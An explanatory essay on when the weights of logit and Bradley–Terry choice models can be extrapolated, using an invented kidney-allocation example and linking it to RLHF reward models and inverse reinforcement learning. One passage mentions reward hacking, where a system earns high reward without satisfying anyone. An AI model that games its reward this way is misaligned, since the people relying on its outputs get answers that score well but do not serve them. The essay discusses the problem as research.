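# When the values in a simple model of human choices can be extrapolated

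## What a choice model is and what it means to extrapolate one

A choice model is a formula that turns the features of the available options into the probability that a person picks each one. Transport planners use choice models to forecast how many commuters will take a train instead of a car, and companies use them to estimate which of several products a customer will buy. The formula contains a few adjustable numbers, called weights, which a researcher sets using choices people have already made.

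The psychologists L. L. Thurstone (1927) and R. Duncan Luce (1959) developed early probabilistic models of choice. In 1974 the economist Daniel McFadden connected such models to economic theory, work for which he shared the 2000 Nobel prize in economics. Companies that train AI systems now use the same mathematics to score the systems' outputs.

Every set of weights comes from particular options, people and circumstances, which together make up the model's fitted range. Extrapolating a choice model means using its weights outside that range. This can work very well or fail badly, and a close match to the original choices is not enough to tell which will happen.

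### A model with two weights

Suppose that a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it, and that a researcher asks a large number of people which patient should get it. (Real studies of kidney allocation exist, but this example and all its numbers are invented.) The researcher records two features of each patient, the years of life that a transplant would add and the number of dependents, and arrives at this formula:

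utility = 0.10 × years of life gained + 0.30 × number of dependents

Utility here means the number that a choice model gives an option. People are more likely to choose an option with a higher number. Despite the name, it is an open question whether utility also measures how valuable the option is.

Patient A would gain 20 years and has no dependents, so A's utility is 2.0. Patient B would gain 10 years and has two dependents, which gives 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6. The standard way to get from utilities to probabilities is the logit model, which makes each option's probability proportional to the exponential of its utility:

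P(A) = e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.6) = 1 / (1 + e^-0.4) ≈ 0.60

For pairs, this formula is called the Bradley–Terry model. With a longer menu (the set of options offered together), each extra option adds its own exponential to the denominator, so the model assumes that adding a third patient leaves the odds between A and B unchanged. For a pair, the probability of choosing A follows an S-shaped curve as A's utility rises relative to B's. It is one half when their utilities are equal, and a small change in utility shifts it most near that point. One more year of life for A raises the 0.60 to 0.62. If A's utility were already 4.0 higher than B's, the same year would add less than 0.002.

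TFResource's *Utility-based Choice Theory*, a chapter of an online course on travel modelling, gives several reasons why a choice model uses probabilities even if people know what they want. People misperceive the options, the analyst lacks facts that the chooser has, and choices depend on circumstances that no data set records, such as visitors staying with the family on the day of the trip. The model represents all of this with a random term added to each option's utility. If the random terms are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution, the logit formula follows exactly.

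The fields disagree about what the random term stands for. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), psychologists have treated an individual's choice as random in itself, while McFadden treated the choice as definite and the randomness as a result of what the analyst doesn't know. On the first reading, one person choosing repeatedly between A and B would pick A six times in ten. On the second, six people in ten prefer A and would pick it every time. A survey with one question per person cannot distinguish the two readings. The difference matters for extrapolation because, on the second reading, the 0.60 depends on who was surveyed. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the choices but is not an input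 to the model, and one of its main examples is the identity of the person choosing.

### How the weights come out of the data

Researchers usually estimate the weights by maximum likelihood, which means finding the weights for which the model gives the highest probability to the choices people made.

Another chapter of the same course, TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, works through an example small enough to check by hand. Three commuters choose between car and bus, and travel time is the only feature. The first takes the car, which is 20 minutes faster than the bus. The second takes the car even though it is 10 minutes slower, and the third takes the bus, which is 10 minutes faster. With a weight of zero on travel time, each choice has a probability of one half, and the joint probability of all three is 0.125. A weight of −0.076 per minute raises the joint probability to about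 0.18, the highest any weight gives. The second commuter's choice keeps the weight small, since a strong dislike of travel time would make that choice nearly impossible.

The choices must also vary in the right way. If the researcher in the kidney example had asked only about A and B, and 60% of a huge sample had picked A, then any weights that put A ahead by 0.4 would fit the answers equally well. There are endlessly many such weights, and they part company as soon as B faces a new patient C, who would gain 12 years and has no dependents:

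| Weight per year | Weight per dependent | Probability of A over B | Probability of C over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.23 |

A few hundred answers about C and B would help us choose between these rows, but a million more about A and B would not.

Two things stay undetermined no matter how varied the data are. The first is the zero point of the utility scale. Adding 5 to every patient's utility changes no probability, so A's score of 2.0 has meaning only in comparison with another patient's score and is not evidence that giving A the kidney is good.

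The second is the scale. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* shows that we can estimate from the data only the product of each weight and a scale factor, which shrinks as the random term grows. For example, two groups of people might both treat one dependent as worth three years of life. If unrecorded influences play a larger part in the second group's answers, its estimated weights might be 0.05 and 0.15 instead of 0.10 and 0.30, and it would pick A over B 55% of the time instead of 60%. *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) describes the same pattern among individuals. People whose choices depend heavily on factors outside the model have small weights on everything inside it. So the ratio between two weights, here the rate at which people trade years against dependents, can carry over to new people even when the weights and the predicted percentages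 do not.

### The same formula in AI training

Developers of chatbots apply the formula to pieces of text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people look at two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, a learned function that scores an AI system's outputs. If it gives answer a the score r(a) and answer b the score r(b), the probability that a person prefers a is

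P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

This is the kidney formula with rewards in place of utilities. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, presents it as the standard form of a reward model, fitted by maximum likelihood. The formula was deliberately borrowed from psychology. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces its use in an influential 2017 paper on RLHF to a choice rule that Luce and another psychologist, Roger Shepard, proposed in the 1950s.

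The kidney model computes utility with two weights, so anyone can read off how much a dependent adds. But a reward model for a chatbot is typically a large neural network that takes in the whole text, so it has no short list of features to inspect, and its fitted range is much harder to describe. The zero point of its rewards is still arbitrary, as it was for the patients' utilities.

### Fit, held-out choices and new domains

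Suppose 1,000 members of the public have answered the kidney survey online. The easiest check is fit, meaning how closely the model reproduces the answers used to estimate its weights. A model with enough weights can reproduce nearly any set of answers, including patterns that arose by chance. In a held-out test, the researcher therefore sets aside 200 of the answers, estimates the weights from the other 800 and predicts the 200. A model that has only fitted chance patterns will predict the 200 poorly. But the 200 answers come from the same survey, with the same wording and the same sort of patients, so predicting them well is not evidence that the model would predict choices in any other setting.

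To test extrapolation, a researcher needs choices from a new domain. A domain is a set of choices that people make under one set of conditions, such as one subject pool, one kind of question or one city. The choices of transplant surgeons in another country would be a new domain for the kidney model. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) formally distinguishes this kind of test from an ordinary held-out test, in which the choices used for estimation and testing come from the same distribution. In the paper's framework, the distribution varies from domain to domain, and a model's transfer error is its average error on a sample from a domain that was not used in estimation.

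The two tests can favour different models. Andrews and colleagues studied the sure amounts of money that people consider as good as a given gamble. Flexible machine-learning algorithms were slightly better than standard economic models at predicting held-out answers from most of the subject pools, but the economic models were more reliable at predicting answers from a pool that was not in the data.

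The analyst decides what counts as a domain, and that choice determines which new cases the results are about. Suppose that several papers each report experiments at several sites. Andrews and colleagues point out that an analyst who treats each site as a domain learns about further sites, many of them in the papers already at hand, while one who treats each paper as a domain learns about further papers. Similarly, a researcher who leaves out one British hospital at a time learns how the kidney model performs at British hospitals, but surgeons in Japan could still answer quite differently.

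### Covariate shift and model shift

A new domain can differ from the old one in its options or in how people respond to them. Statisticians call the first change covariate shift and the second model shift. *Precise High-Dimensional Asymptotics for Quantifying Heterogeneous Transfers* (2020) studies each in linear regression, first changing the distribution of the features while the coefficients stay fixed, then the reverse.

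As an example of covariate shift, suppose the kidney survey covers patients who would gain between 5 and 20 years, and a children's hospital then adopts the model. A child who would gain 50 years scores 5.0. A parent with 20 years to gain and two dependents scores 2.6, so the model predicts that 92% of people would choose the child. This prediction can be wrong even though the people have not changed. Perhaps each year beyond the twentieth counts only half as much to them. The child's utility is then 3.5 and the true share is 71%. No answer in the survey could have revealed this, because no patient in it gained more than 20 years. Even if every year does count the same, a small error in the weight per year has a larger effect when the two patients differ by more years. An error of 0.02 shifts the comparison of A with B by 0.2 and the comparison of the child with the parent by 0.6.

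Model shift can happen even when the patients are the same. Suppose a new group of respondents judges A and B and gives each dependent a weight of 0.60. B's utility rises to 2.2, A's stays at 2.0, and the share that chooses A falls from 60% to 45%. The noisier group in the earlier example, with its halved weights, is also a case of model shift, though a milder one, because the majority still favours A.

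Someone who knows which patients the children's hospital treats can see from the records that these patients lie outside the fitted range, and can ask the original respondents new questions about children. But model shift can't be detected from patient records, only from choices made by the new people or under the new conditions. In practice, a move from one setting to another will often involve both kinds of change.

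### What the weights are for

The accuracy a user needs depends on the use, and prediction needs the least. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences observes that economists have mostly cared about aggregates, such as the fraction of a population that selects an alternative, and some of the errors about individuals cancel in a fraction. Economists still have good reason to worry about extrapolation, because they often want to forecast the effect of something that does not exist yet. McFadden recalled in ACCESS Magazine that the planning models of around 1970 were not useful for answering questions about a new rail line. He chose the Bay Area Rapid Transit system, then under construction in San Francisco, as an "acid test" of whether his own models could forecast demand for an entirely new way to travel.

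A forecaster can predict people's choices even when those choices are unwise. If respondents wrongly believe that kidneys usually fail in older patients, weights that reflect this mistake will predict their choices better than weights that correct for it.

For advice, by contrast, the mistaken belief makes the weights worse. A hospital that recommends patients by their scores needs utility to track what people value, as does a ministry that cites the scores to show that one allocation rule is better for the public than another. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues distinguish utility from choice by using the word "preferences" only for the hidden utility. Some psychologists have a more basic worry. They have argued from reversals in people's choices that there are no stable preferences behind them, while others explain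 the same reversals by stable preferences and noisy comparisons. If the first group is right, a model may predict choices well and still contain no values to extrapolate to a new case.

Errors in the weights matter most when the model is used to search for the option with the highest score. If the kidney model predicts 1,000 choices, it can be badly wrong about one unusual patient with little effect on its average accuracy. But a search through 1,000 patients for the highest score may pick that patient. Someone whose record lists 12 dependents gets 3.6 points for them, as much as for 36 extra years of life, even if nobody in the survey judged a patient with more than two. The 12 could be a typing error. Options that the model overrates rank near the top along with the good ones, and a wider search finds more of them. Even a firm that doesn't care about welfare and only wants the best-selling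 design has this problem, because it needs accurate scores for designs that no customer has seen, whether or not its customers choose well.

People who train AI systems routinely carry out such a search. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts economics, whose central task is to understand the world, with reinforcement learning, whose central task is to act in it. Developers first fit a reward model to describe human choices and then use it as a target. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the second step, in which developers adjust the chatbot to maximise expected reward, with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour. The *Conclusion* to Stanford's online textbook on learning from human preferences lists two dangers. Preferences that people express in one context may not generalise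 to the settings where the system is deployed, and a system may earn high reward without satisfying anyone, which researchers call reward hacking. The penalty limits how far the search can go but doesn't correct the scores of the answers that remain within reach.

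## Why a good fit does not settle what people value

### Two formulas with the same fit

Suppose the kidney survey covers patients who would gain up to 25 years of life, and the two-weight formula fits the answers closely. A variant of the formula gives 0.10 for each of the first 25 years, nothing for later years, and the same 0.30 per dependent. No patient in the survey would gain more than 25 years, so the two formulas agree on every patient's utility. They will score the same on any held-out test, no matter how many people take the survey.

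The hospital then has one kidney and two new patients. One would gain 60 years and has no dependents, and the other would gain 25 years and has two dependents.

| Formula | Utility of the 60-year patient | Utility of the 25-year patient | Probability of choosing the 60-year patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 6.0 | 3.1 | 0.95 |
| Flat after 25 years | 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.35 |

Both formulas are plausible, since some people value every year of life equally and others might feel that 25 more years is already a fair share. The linear formula is simpler because it needs no cutoff, but its simplicity is not evidence of how people would judge a gain of 60 years.

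The researchers can settle this disagreement by asking people about the new patients. Suppose that 35% choose the 60-year patient. The flat formula then predicted better, but the hospital still doesn't know why people answered as they did. They may care little about years beyond the 25th, or they may have wrongly doubted that anyone could gain 60 years from a transplant and discounted the figure. Giving the kidney to the 25-year patient respects their values if they care little about the later years, but repeats their mistake if they doubted the figure. Both explanations predict the same 35%, so more answers to the same question would not show which is right.

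### One behaviour, many possible values

AI researchers meet this problem in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the attempt to infer people's goals from their behaviour. Its equivalent of utility is a reward function, which scores each action a person could take in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which includes the person's biases and turns the reward function into actions. An observer sees only the actions that the two produce together.

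To make the observer's task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Someone who always gives the kidney to the patient with more years to gain may want to save as many years as possible and choose well. But the same choices would come from someone who wants to save as few years as possible and gets it wrong every time, or from someone who wants nothing and follows a fixed habit.

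The logit model has the same ambiguity. If we reverse the sign of every utility and also assume that people favour options with low utility, the two minus signs cancel, and the model still predicts that people choose patient A over patient B 60% of the time.

Behaviour alone rules out no reward function, because a planner that ignores its reward function can be paired with any of them and still produce the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an AI system does on a person's behalf, there is a reward function compatible with all of the person's behaviour under which the system falls short of the best outcome by at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

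Preferring the simplest account that fits doesn't settle what a person values, even though the story of someone who tries to waste kidneys and always fails may seem needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it down. Any account that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a bare description of the behaviour. A few extra lines of code turn that description into a complete account. One version gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and adds a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Another says that the person wants nothing and simply behaves this way. These empty accounts are therefore about as short as any account that fits can be. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the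 planner also takes very little code, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

The sensible account is probably longer, since it has to record how strong each human bias is. For example, experiments have found that an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible account is longer. Their other results hold for any programming language in which a handful of basic operations are short to write. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity would still fail to distinguish a reward function from its negative.

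People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation. Anyone who reads the kidney weights as values also relies on such assumptions. One is that respondents want kidneys to do good rather than go to waste, which is hardly controversial. The 35% result is harder to interpret, because reasonable people could disagree about whether it reflects a value or an error.

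### Why complete data would still need a theory of mistakes

The AI researcher Paul Christiano posed a version of this puzzle that he named the "easy goal inference problem". The task is to find a reasonable approximation of what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

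A perfect model of people's behaviour includes their mistakes. To give better advice than the respondents would, a system has to leave out the mistaken parts of their behaviour, and the model's accuracy doesn't show which parts those are. Christiano therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair". He doubts that writing down how people depart from pursuing their goals would be any easier than writing down a complete model of their behaviour.

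He makes an exception for narrow domains, where people act more or less rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He argues that inferring goals from behaviour can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city. It is unclear whether the kidney survey counts as a narrow domain, because it has only two features but the answers also depend on what people believe about medicine and what they think is fair.

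Economists have the same difficulty with decisions that unfold over time, such as when to retire. These choices depend on what people want, what they expect to happen and how much they discount the future. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), choices alone cannot identify all three. A common remedy is to fix the reward of one action in every situation. With 10 situations and three actions in each, there are 30 unknown rewards but only 20 independent choice probabilities. Fixing one reward per situation leaves 20 unknowns, which the data can identify if the analyst already knows people's expectations and discounting. But a model with as many unknowns as independent choice probabilities can match any pattern of choices, so the choices cannot be used to test whether the fixed rewards are correct.

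### How much a slightly wrong error model matters

Every model of human error will be somewhat wrong. If small flaws in it led to wildly wrong conclusions about what people want, there would be little point in improving it. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how errors in the model relate to errors in those conclusions. The standard assumption in this field is "noisy rationality", another name for the logit model, in which people take better actions more often.

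They first proved that when actions vary continuously, a person's behaviour can be as close as you like to the assumed model and their data can still lead to a badly wrong reward function. In the proof, the person departs from the model on exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

Their second result is more encouraging. It requires, roughly, that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises, it does not become more attractive again as the parameter rises further. Under that condition, the expected squared error in the inferred reward parameters is at most a constant times the average gap between the assumed and actual behaviour. Improving the model of the person therefore lowers the limit on the error in the inferred reward.

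Hong and colleagues then studied more natural biases. In small grid worlds, simulated people headed for a goal of unknown value, past lava traps and a nearer stop with a smaller reward. Some underestimated the chance of a slip, and others cared too much about the near future. In the video game Lunar Lander, 10 real people tried to land a spacecraft on a pad, and the researchers trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the assumed model from a near-perfect player towards the real players, the error in the inferred reward fell, and a small flaw in the model never produced a terrible inference.

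These results are good news for anyone with a decent error model, but they leave out two problems that matter for extrapolation. Hong and colleagues assumed that the data determine a single reward function, so they did not address the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described. They also measured error in the reward parameters, not in the results of acting on them. A new environment can magnify the effect of a small error in the parameters, just as a wider gap in years magnifies the effect of a small error in the weight per year.

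Skalse and Abate (2024) reached a less reassuring result in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They worked out exactly how far behaviour can depart from an assumed model before the error in the inferred reward passes a given limit, and concluded that very mild departures can cause very large errors. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they extended the analysis to all the most common behavioural models in the field. Their results are compatible with those of Hong and colleagues, who also found that the worst case is bad. The disagreement is about how often real people come near the worst case, and data from 10 players of one video game is not enough to resolve it.

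The kind of error matters as well as its size. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares inference that uses the right kind of irrationality with inference that always assumes noisy rationality. The wrong assumption made inference much worse than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for them to take into account. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the person doesn't care much for the larger reward, while an observer who knows the person is short-sighted would not.

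### The economists' case for extrapolating

Economists have known about these ambiguities for decades and extrapolate anyway. Heckman and Vytlacil say the central tasks of economics include forecasting the effects of policies in new environments and predicting the effects of policies that have never been tried. Both tasks require going beyond the available data.

Economists who build structural models look for something that stays the same when circumstances change. *Structural Models* (Galiani and Pantano, 2021) gives the example of people deciding how many hours to work. If a government only wants to know how wages affect hours, past variation in wages may be enough. But suppose it plans an income tax with brackets that have never existed. If people would trade income against free time in the same way under the new tax, an economist can estimate that trade-off from past choices, work out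 what each person would earn under the new tax, and calculate the hours that would suit them best.

This works only if the trade-off stays the same. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argued that it does, proposing that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people. They also addressed examples that seem to show the opposite, such as people who want more good music after listening to a lot of it. In their account, listening builds skill, so an hour of music yields more appreciation than it used to. People listen more because appreciation now takes less time to get, while their taste for it stays constant.

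Explanations of this kind stop economists from giving up whenever behaviour changes. But they also make the theory hard to refute, since a new hidden quantity can account for almost any apparent change in taste. Stigler and Becker accept that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. To predict what new people will do, a forecaster also needs to know how much of the hidden quantity they have.

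In Snowberg (2023), *The Stability of Behavioral (and Other) Measures*, a representative sample of Americans took a survey repeatedly over a year, with real incentives. The distribution of choices hardly moved, although individuals' choices could vary considerably. This supports forecasts about the same population facing the same questions, but people whose answers to familiar questions are stable can still respond unexpectedly to new ones. Rust, in *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, warns that perhaps no parameters truly stay fixed when policy changes.

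Galiani and Pantano acknowledge that the analyst must be right about the goal that people pursue, and that people must succeed in choosing the best way to reach it. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the analyst assumes the form of the reward function and the whole of the planner. Economists therefore add the assumptions that the argument about ambiguity calls for, which doesn't refute it, and then check the resulting forecasts, some of which have done well. Galiani and Pantano recommend holding back part of the experimental evidence for this check, ideally a randomised trial. A successful forecast is good evidence that the assumed goal and planner predict behaviour together, which is enough for a railway deciding how many seats to provide. It can't show that each is right separately, since a reversed goal with a reversed planner would have made the same forecast.

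The psychological modelling paper *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) fits people's social choices with richer utility functions than earlier work used, and concludes that the values behind a choice can be recovered from the choice itself. This may well be true if people choose in roughly the way the model assumes. The paper leaves richer models of how people reason and choose to future work, and the 35% problem arises in those models.

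### The argument that values are compact

A different hope, from AI research, is that a learner that already understands the world might need only a few examples to pick out human values, because they form a compact concept that it already has. A commenter on *Alignment By Default*, the essay discussed below, gives an analogy. If someone who doesn't speak your language points at two power outlets in a row, you conclude that they mean power outlets rather than places to avoid touching with a screwdriver, although both ideas fit the evidence.

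In *Alignment By Default*, John Wentworth concedes that predictive power alone doesn't identify human values. A simulation of every molecule in a human body would predict behaviour perfectly, but nothing in it would be labelled as a value. Neural networks can't track every molecule, so they have to summarise. Networks trained on images often end up with a simple internal signal for trees, such as the activity of a single neuron. Wentworth explains this by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information relevant at a distance and drops the rest. He argues that people are a natural abstraction too, and that they have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would contain a simple representation of human values.

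Developers would then train the system on human feedback, which is always an imperfect stand-in for what people value. The system might use the concept it already has, because that is easier than learning the quirks of the feedback. For this to happen, the feedback must be good enough to point to human values but too noisy to reveal exactly how people produced it. Wentworth, the argument's best-known advocate, gives this step a 10–20% chance of working if the first step succeeds, and the whole path a chance of about 10%.

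One reviewer thought 10% much too high. The reviewer argued that "human values" in the ordinary sense are full of contradictions, and that the values people would hold after long and careful reflection are so unfamiliar that ten examples would not help anyone recognise them. Another reviewer agreed that understanding the world could reduce the number of examples a learner needs, but pointed out that the learner still needs some, along with an account of how they relate to values. Wentworth later stressed that he was confident only about the inputs to human values. People care about trees, cars and other people, not random collections of atoms, but what they want for those things varies much more across cultures.

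If Wentworth is right about the inputs, a good learner will identify years of life and dependents in the kidney model without help, but it may not learn the right weights or whether additional years stop adding value at 25.

Even an accurate idea of what people want may not be enough for a system to act as they want, as Dragan (2024) explains in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. Dragan used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a carefully built house of cards. By 2024 a chatbot could say that the owner probably wanted to keep it. But developers were still training systems to maximise a reward learned from feedback, and had no reliable way to make them pursue what they understood people to want. Asking the system was also unreliable, since Dragan showed a model reversing its answer to a moral question when the prompt no longer asked for an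 explanation.

### Agreement on familiar cases

The compactness argument depends on people's examples pointing to one concept. Scott Alexander's essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) gives a reason to doubt that they do. A child learns that a rich man with a loving family is happy and that a prisoner in chronic pain is not. These examples fit both happiness as satisfaction with life and happiness as frequent good feelings, because the two usually go together. But Scandinavian countries rank highest when surveys ask people to rate their lives, and Latin American countries rank highest when surveys ask about positive emotion. Two people who learned the word "happy" from the same examples can therefore disagree about whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier.

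Alexander thinks morality works the same way. Charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong under utilitarian, religious and rule-based theories, but these theories lead to completely different worlds when followed to their limits. He compares them to the train lines of the San Francisco Bay Area, which share a route through the centre and then run to opposite ends of the map.

The comparison with train lines is more worrying than the one in the essay's title. The person with the strongest grip may not have the strongest arm, but their arm is still strong, so choosing by the wrong measure does little harm. With moral theories, however, the best outcome under one can be among the worst under another. Distance from the fitted range also matters. The kidney formulas differ by only 0.1 for a patient who would gain 26 years, but by 3.5 for one who would gain 60. A user who goes slightly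 beyond the range therefore risks much less than one who searches for the most extreme option available.

Alexander adds that the conflict exists within a single person. His own moral intuition is to follow all the lines at once, which is impossible after they separate. If that is typical, people's answers about extreme cases may not reflect any view they held before being asked. He notes that this is a problem for people who, like him, think that morality depends on what we mean by it. Someone who believes in moral facts independent of our concepts can say that one line is correct, even if we might not be able to learn which from a survey.

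### What a utility leaves out

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against using preferences as a stand-in for values, even in ordinary cases. A preference only ranks one option above another. Values such as health, honesty or helpfulness have content, which people use to form preferences when they face a choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that without knowing people's reasons, we are unlikely to predict how their preferences will carry over to new options in ways they would endorse.

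The same weight on dependents can reflect different values. Respondents may favour patients with dependents because they don't want children to lose a parent, or because they worry about who would pay for the dependents' care. If a patient's two dependents are young children with a large inheritance, only respondents with the first reason would still want to favour that patient, but the model adds 0.6 whichever reason respondents have.

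A single utility scale also implies that any two options are comparable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may think that neither option is better, but also that the two are not equally good. A logit model can represent this only by assigning the options similar utilities and a choice probability near one half, as it would for two identical patients.

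Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the model can't be rescued simply by adding a number for a feature such as helpfulness, because judging whether an act is helpful means working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act contributed to it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that utility functions have no practical way to represent how one value justifies another, which makes it hard to tell moral progress from arbitrary change in a model built on them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises current training methods for treating preferences as if they were the same for everyone and never changed.

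*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) rejects fixed preferences. It proposes that people construct preferences on the spot from memories, social context and their sense of who they are, and that behaving rationally is a social norm they learn. It argues by Occam's razor that this explains the same behaviour with fewer assumptions than a utility function for every context. So simplicity can favour an account with no underlying utility, much like Armstrong and Mindermann's example of a person who wants nothing, though this account is a serious psychological theory.

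These criticisms are mostly conceptual and don't measure how much worse a utility model predicts new choices than a model of reasons would. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward function can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one of their values against another. Kidney allocation forces people to choose, since someone has to get the kidney, but they may still have no settled rate of exchange between years and dependents.

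### Which assumptions would close the gap

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that records of behaviour are sometimes not enough to determine the right action. Suppose that two possible worlds would produce exactly the same records but call for different actions. A procedure that relies only on the records behaves identically in both worlds, so its probabilities of being right in each add up to at most one. It must therefore be wrong at least half the time in at least one of them, however long the records are. The paper lists three remedies: reliable statements from people about what they prefer, interventions that change their situation, and justified assumptions that exclude one of the worlds.

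For the kidney model, the main assumptions are these:

| Assumption | What it would settle | Can data test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Each year counts the same beyond the 25th | Linear or flat formula | Yes, with choices about such patients |
| New people weigh the features as the old ones did | Whether the weights carry over | Yes, with choices from the new people |
| Nothing outside the model affects the choices | Whether the weights hold in new circumstances | In part, for circumstances that someone varies or records |
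| People discount large gains because they doubt them | Whether the 35% reflects a mistaken belief | In part, by correcting the belief |
| Years and dependents fit on one scale | Whether one utility can represent people's values | In part, by letting people decline to rank |
| Better-informed answers are closer to people's values | Which answers a hospital should follow | No |
| People aim at what they value and not at its opposite | The sign of every weight | Not from choices alone |

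A forecaster needs only the first three, but a hospital that recommends patients needs the others as well. An experiment can provide part of what the hospital needs. Researchers could show half of the respondents good evidence that the 60-year estimate is reliable. If the share who choose that patient rises from 35% to 70% in this group and stays the same in the other, doubt about the estimate probably explains many of the original answers. To treat the 70% as the better guide to people's values, the hospital must also assume that informed answers deserve more weight, which most people would accept but the experiment would not establish.

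Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a more general assumption of this kind, called resource rationality, which is that people make sensible use of their limited time and attention. It gives testable predictions about when people will make errors, and it gives more weight to decisions they have thought about for longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it may avoid the problem that made simplicity fail, because it assumes from the start that people are trying to achieve something.

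Evidence about how people reach their decisions could help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand and decides to stay in against Bob. She may want his money and think she has the better cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confident play that his cards are even better. She makes the same decision either way, but someone who could inspect her reasoning might be able to tell which explanation was right. They would still have to assume that they had correctly identified which part of her thinking represented Bob's cards and which part represented his manner.

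## Measuring how well the model fits inside its own range

A researcher can use the choices already collected to check whether a simple model has missed something predictable about how people choose, but not to settle what people value. A model that misses a lot in its own data is a poor candidate for extrapolation.

### The share of what is predictable

Suppose the kidney model mispredicts 27% of held-out answers. Whether that is a poor result or close to the best possible depends on how much respondents disagree with each other. If, on average, 75% of respondents agree on which patient in a pair should get the kidney, a model that uses only the two patients' features must mispredict at least 25% of answers.

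Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed a measure that takes this limit into account. They define a model's completeness as the reduction in error that it achieves over a naive baseline, divided by the largest reduction that any model with the same features could achieve:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

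A coin flip would pick the wrong patient half the time, so the kidney model's completeness is (0.50 − 0.27) / (0.50 − 0.25) = 0.92, or 92%.

Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the lowest achievable error with a lookup table. For each question, they record the typical answer in one part of the data and use it to predict the answers in the rest. This requires many answers to each question. A researcher with only a few answers per question can use a flexible machine-learning algorithm instead, but the algorithm may also miss patterns that the simple model misses, which makes the simple model look more complete than it is.

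Raw error can make a model look worse or better than it is. In one data set, 179 students in Zurich named the sure amount of money they considered as good as each of 50 gambles. Cumulative prospect theory, a standard model in which people can give too much weight to small probabilities, had a mean squared error of 67.38. The lookup table's error was 65.58 and the baseline's was 103.81, so the theory was 95% complete despite its seemingly large error. In another experiment, people made up sequences of coin flips, and models predicted the eighth flip from the first seven. The best model's error of 0.2492 was close to the lookup table's 0.2441, but the baseline's was only 0.25, so the model captured just 14% of what was predictable.

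A high score means only that better use of the same features would improve predictions little. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the students into three groups by their answers to five of the gambles, the lowest achievable error fell from 65.58 to 55.45. Before the sorting, differences between people had looked like noise because the model had no information about who was answering.

### Models that could fit almost anything

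Suppose a kidney model had a separate adjustable probability for every pair of patients in the survey. With enough answers per pair, it would be 100% complete whatever respondents had chosen, so we can't learn anything about how people choose from its success. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) attributes the generally high completeness of machine-learning algorithms to this kind of flexibility.

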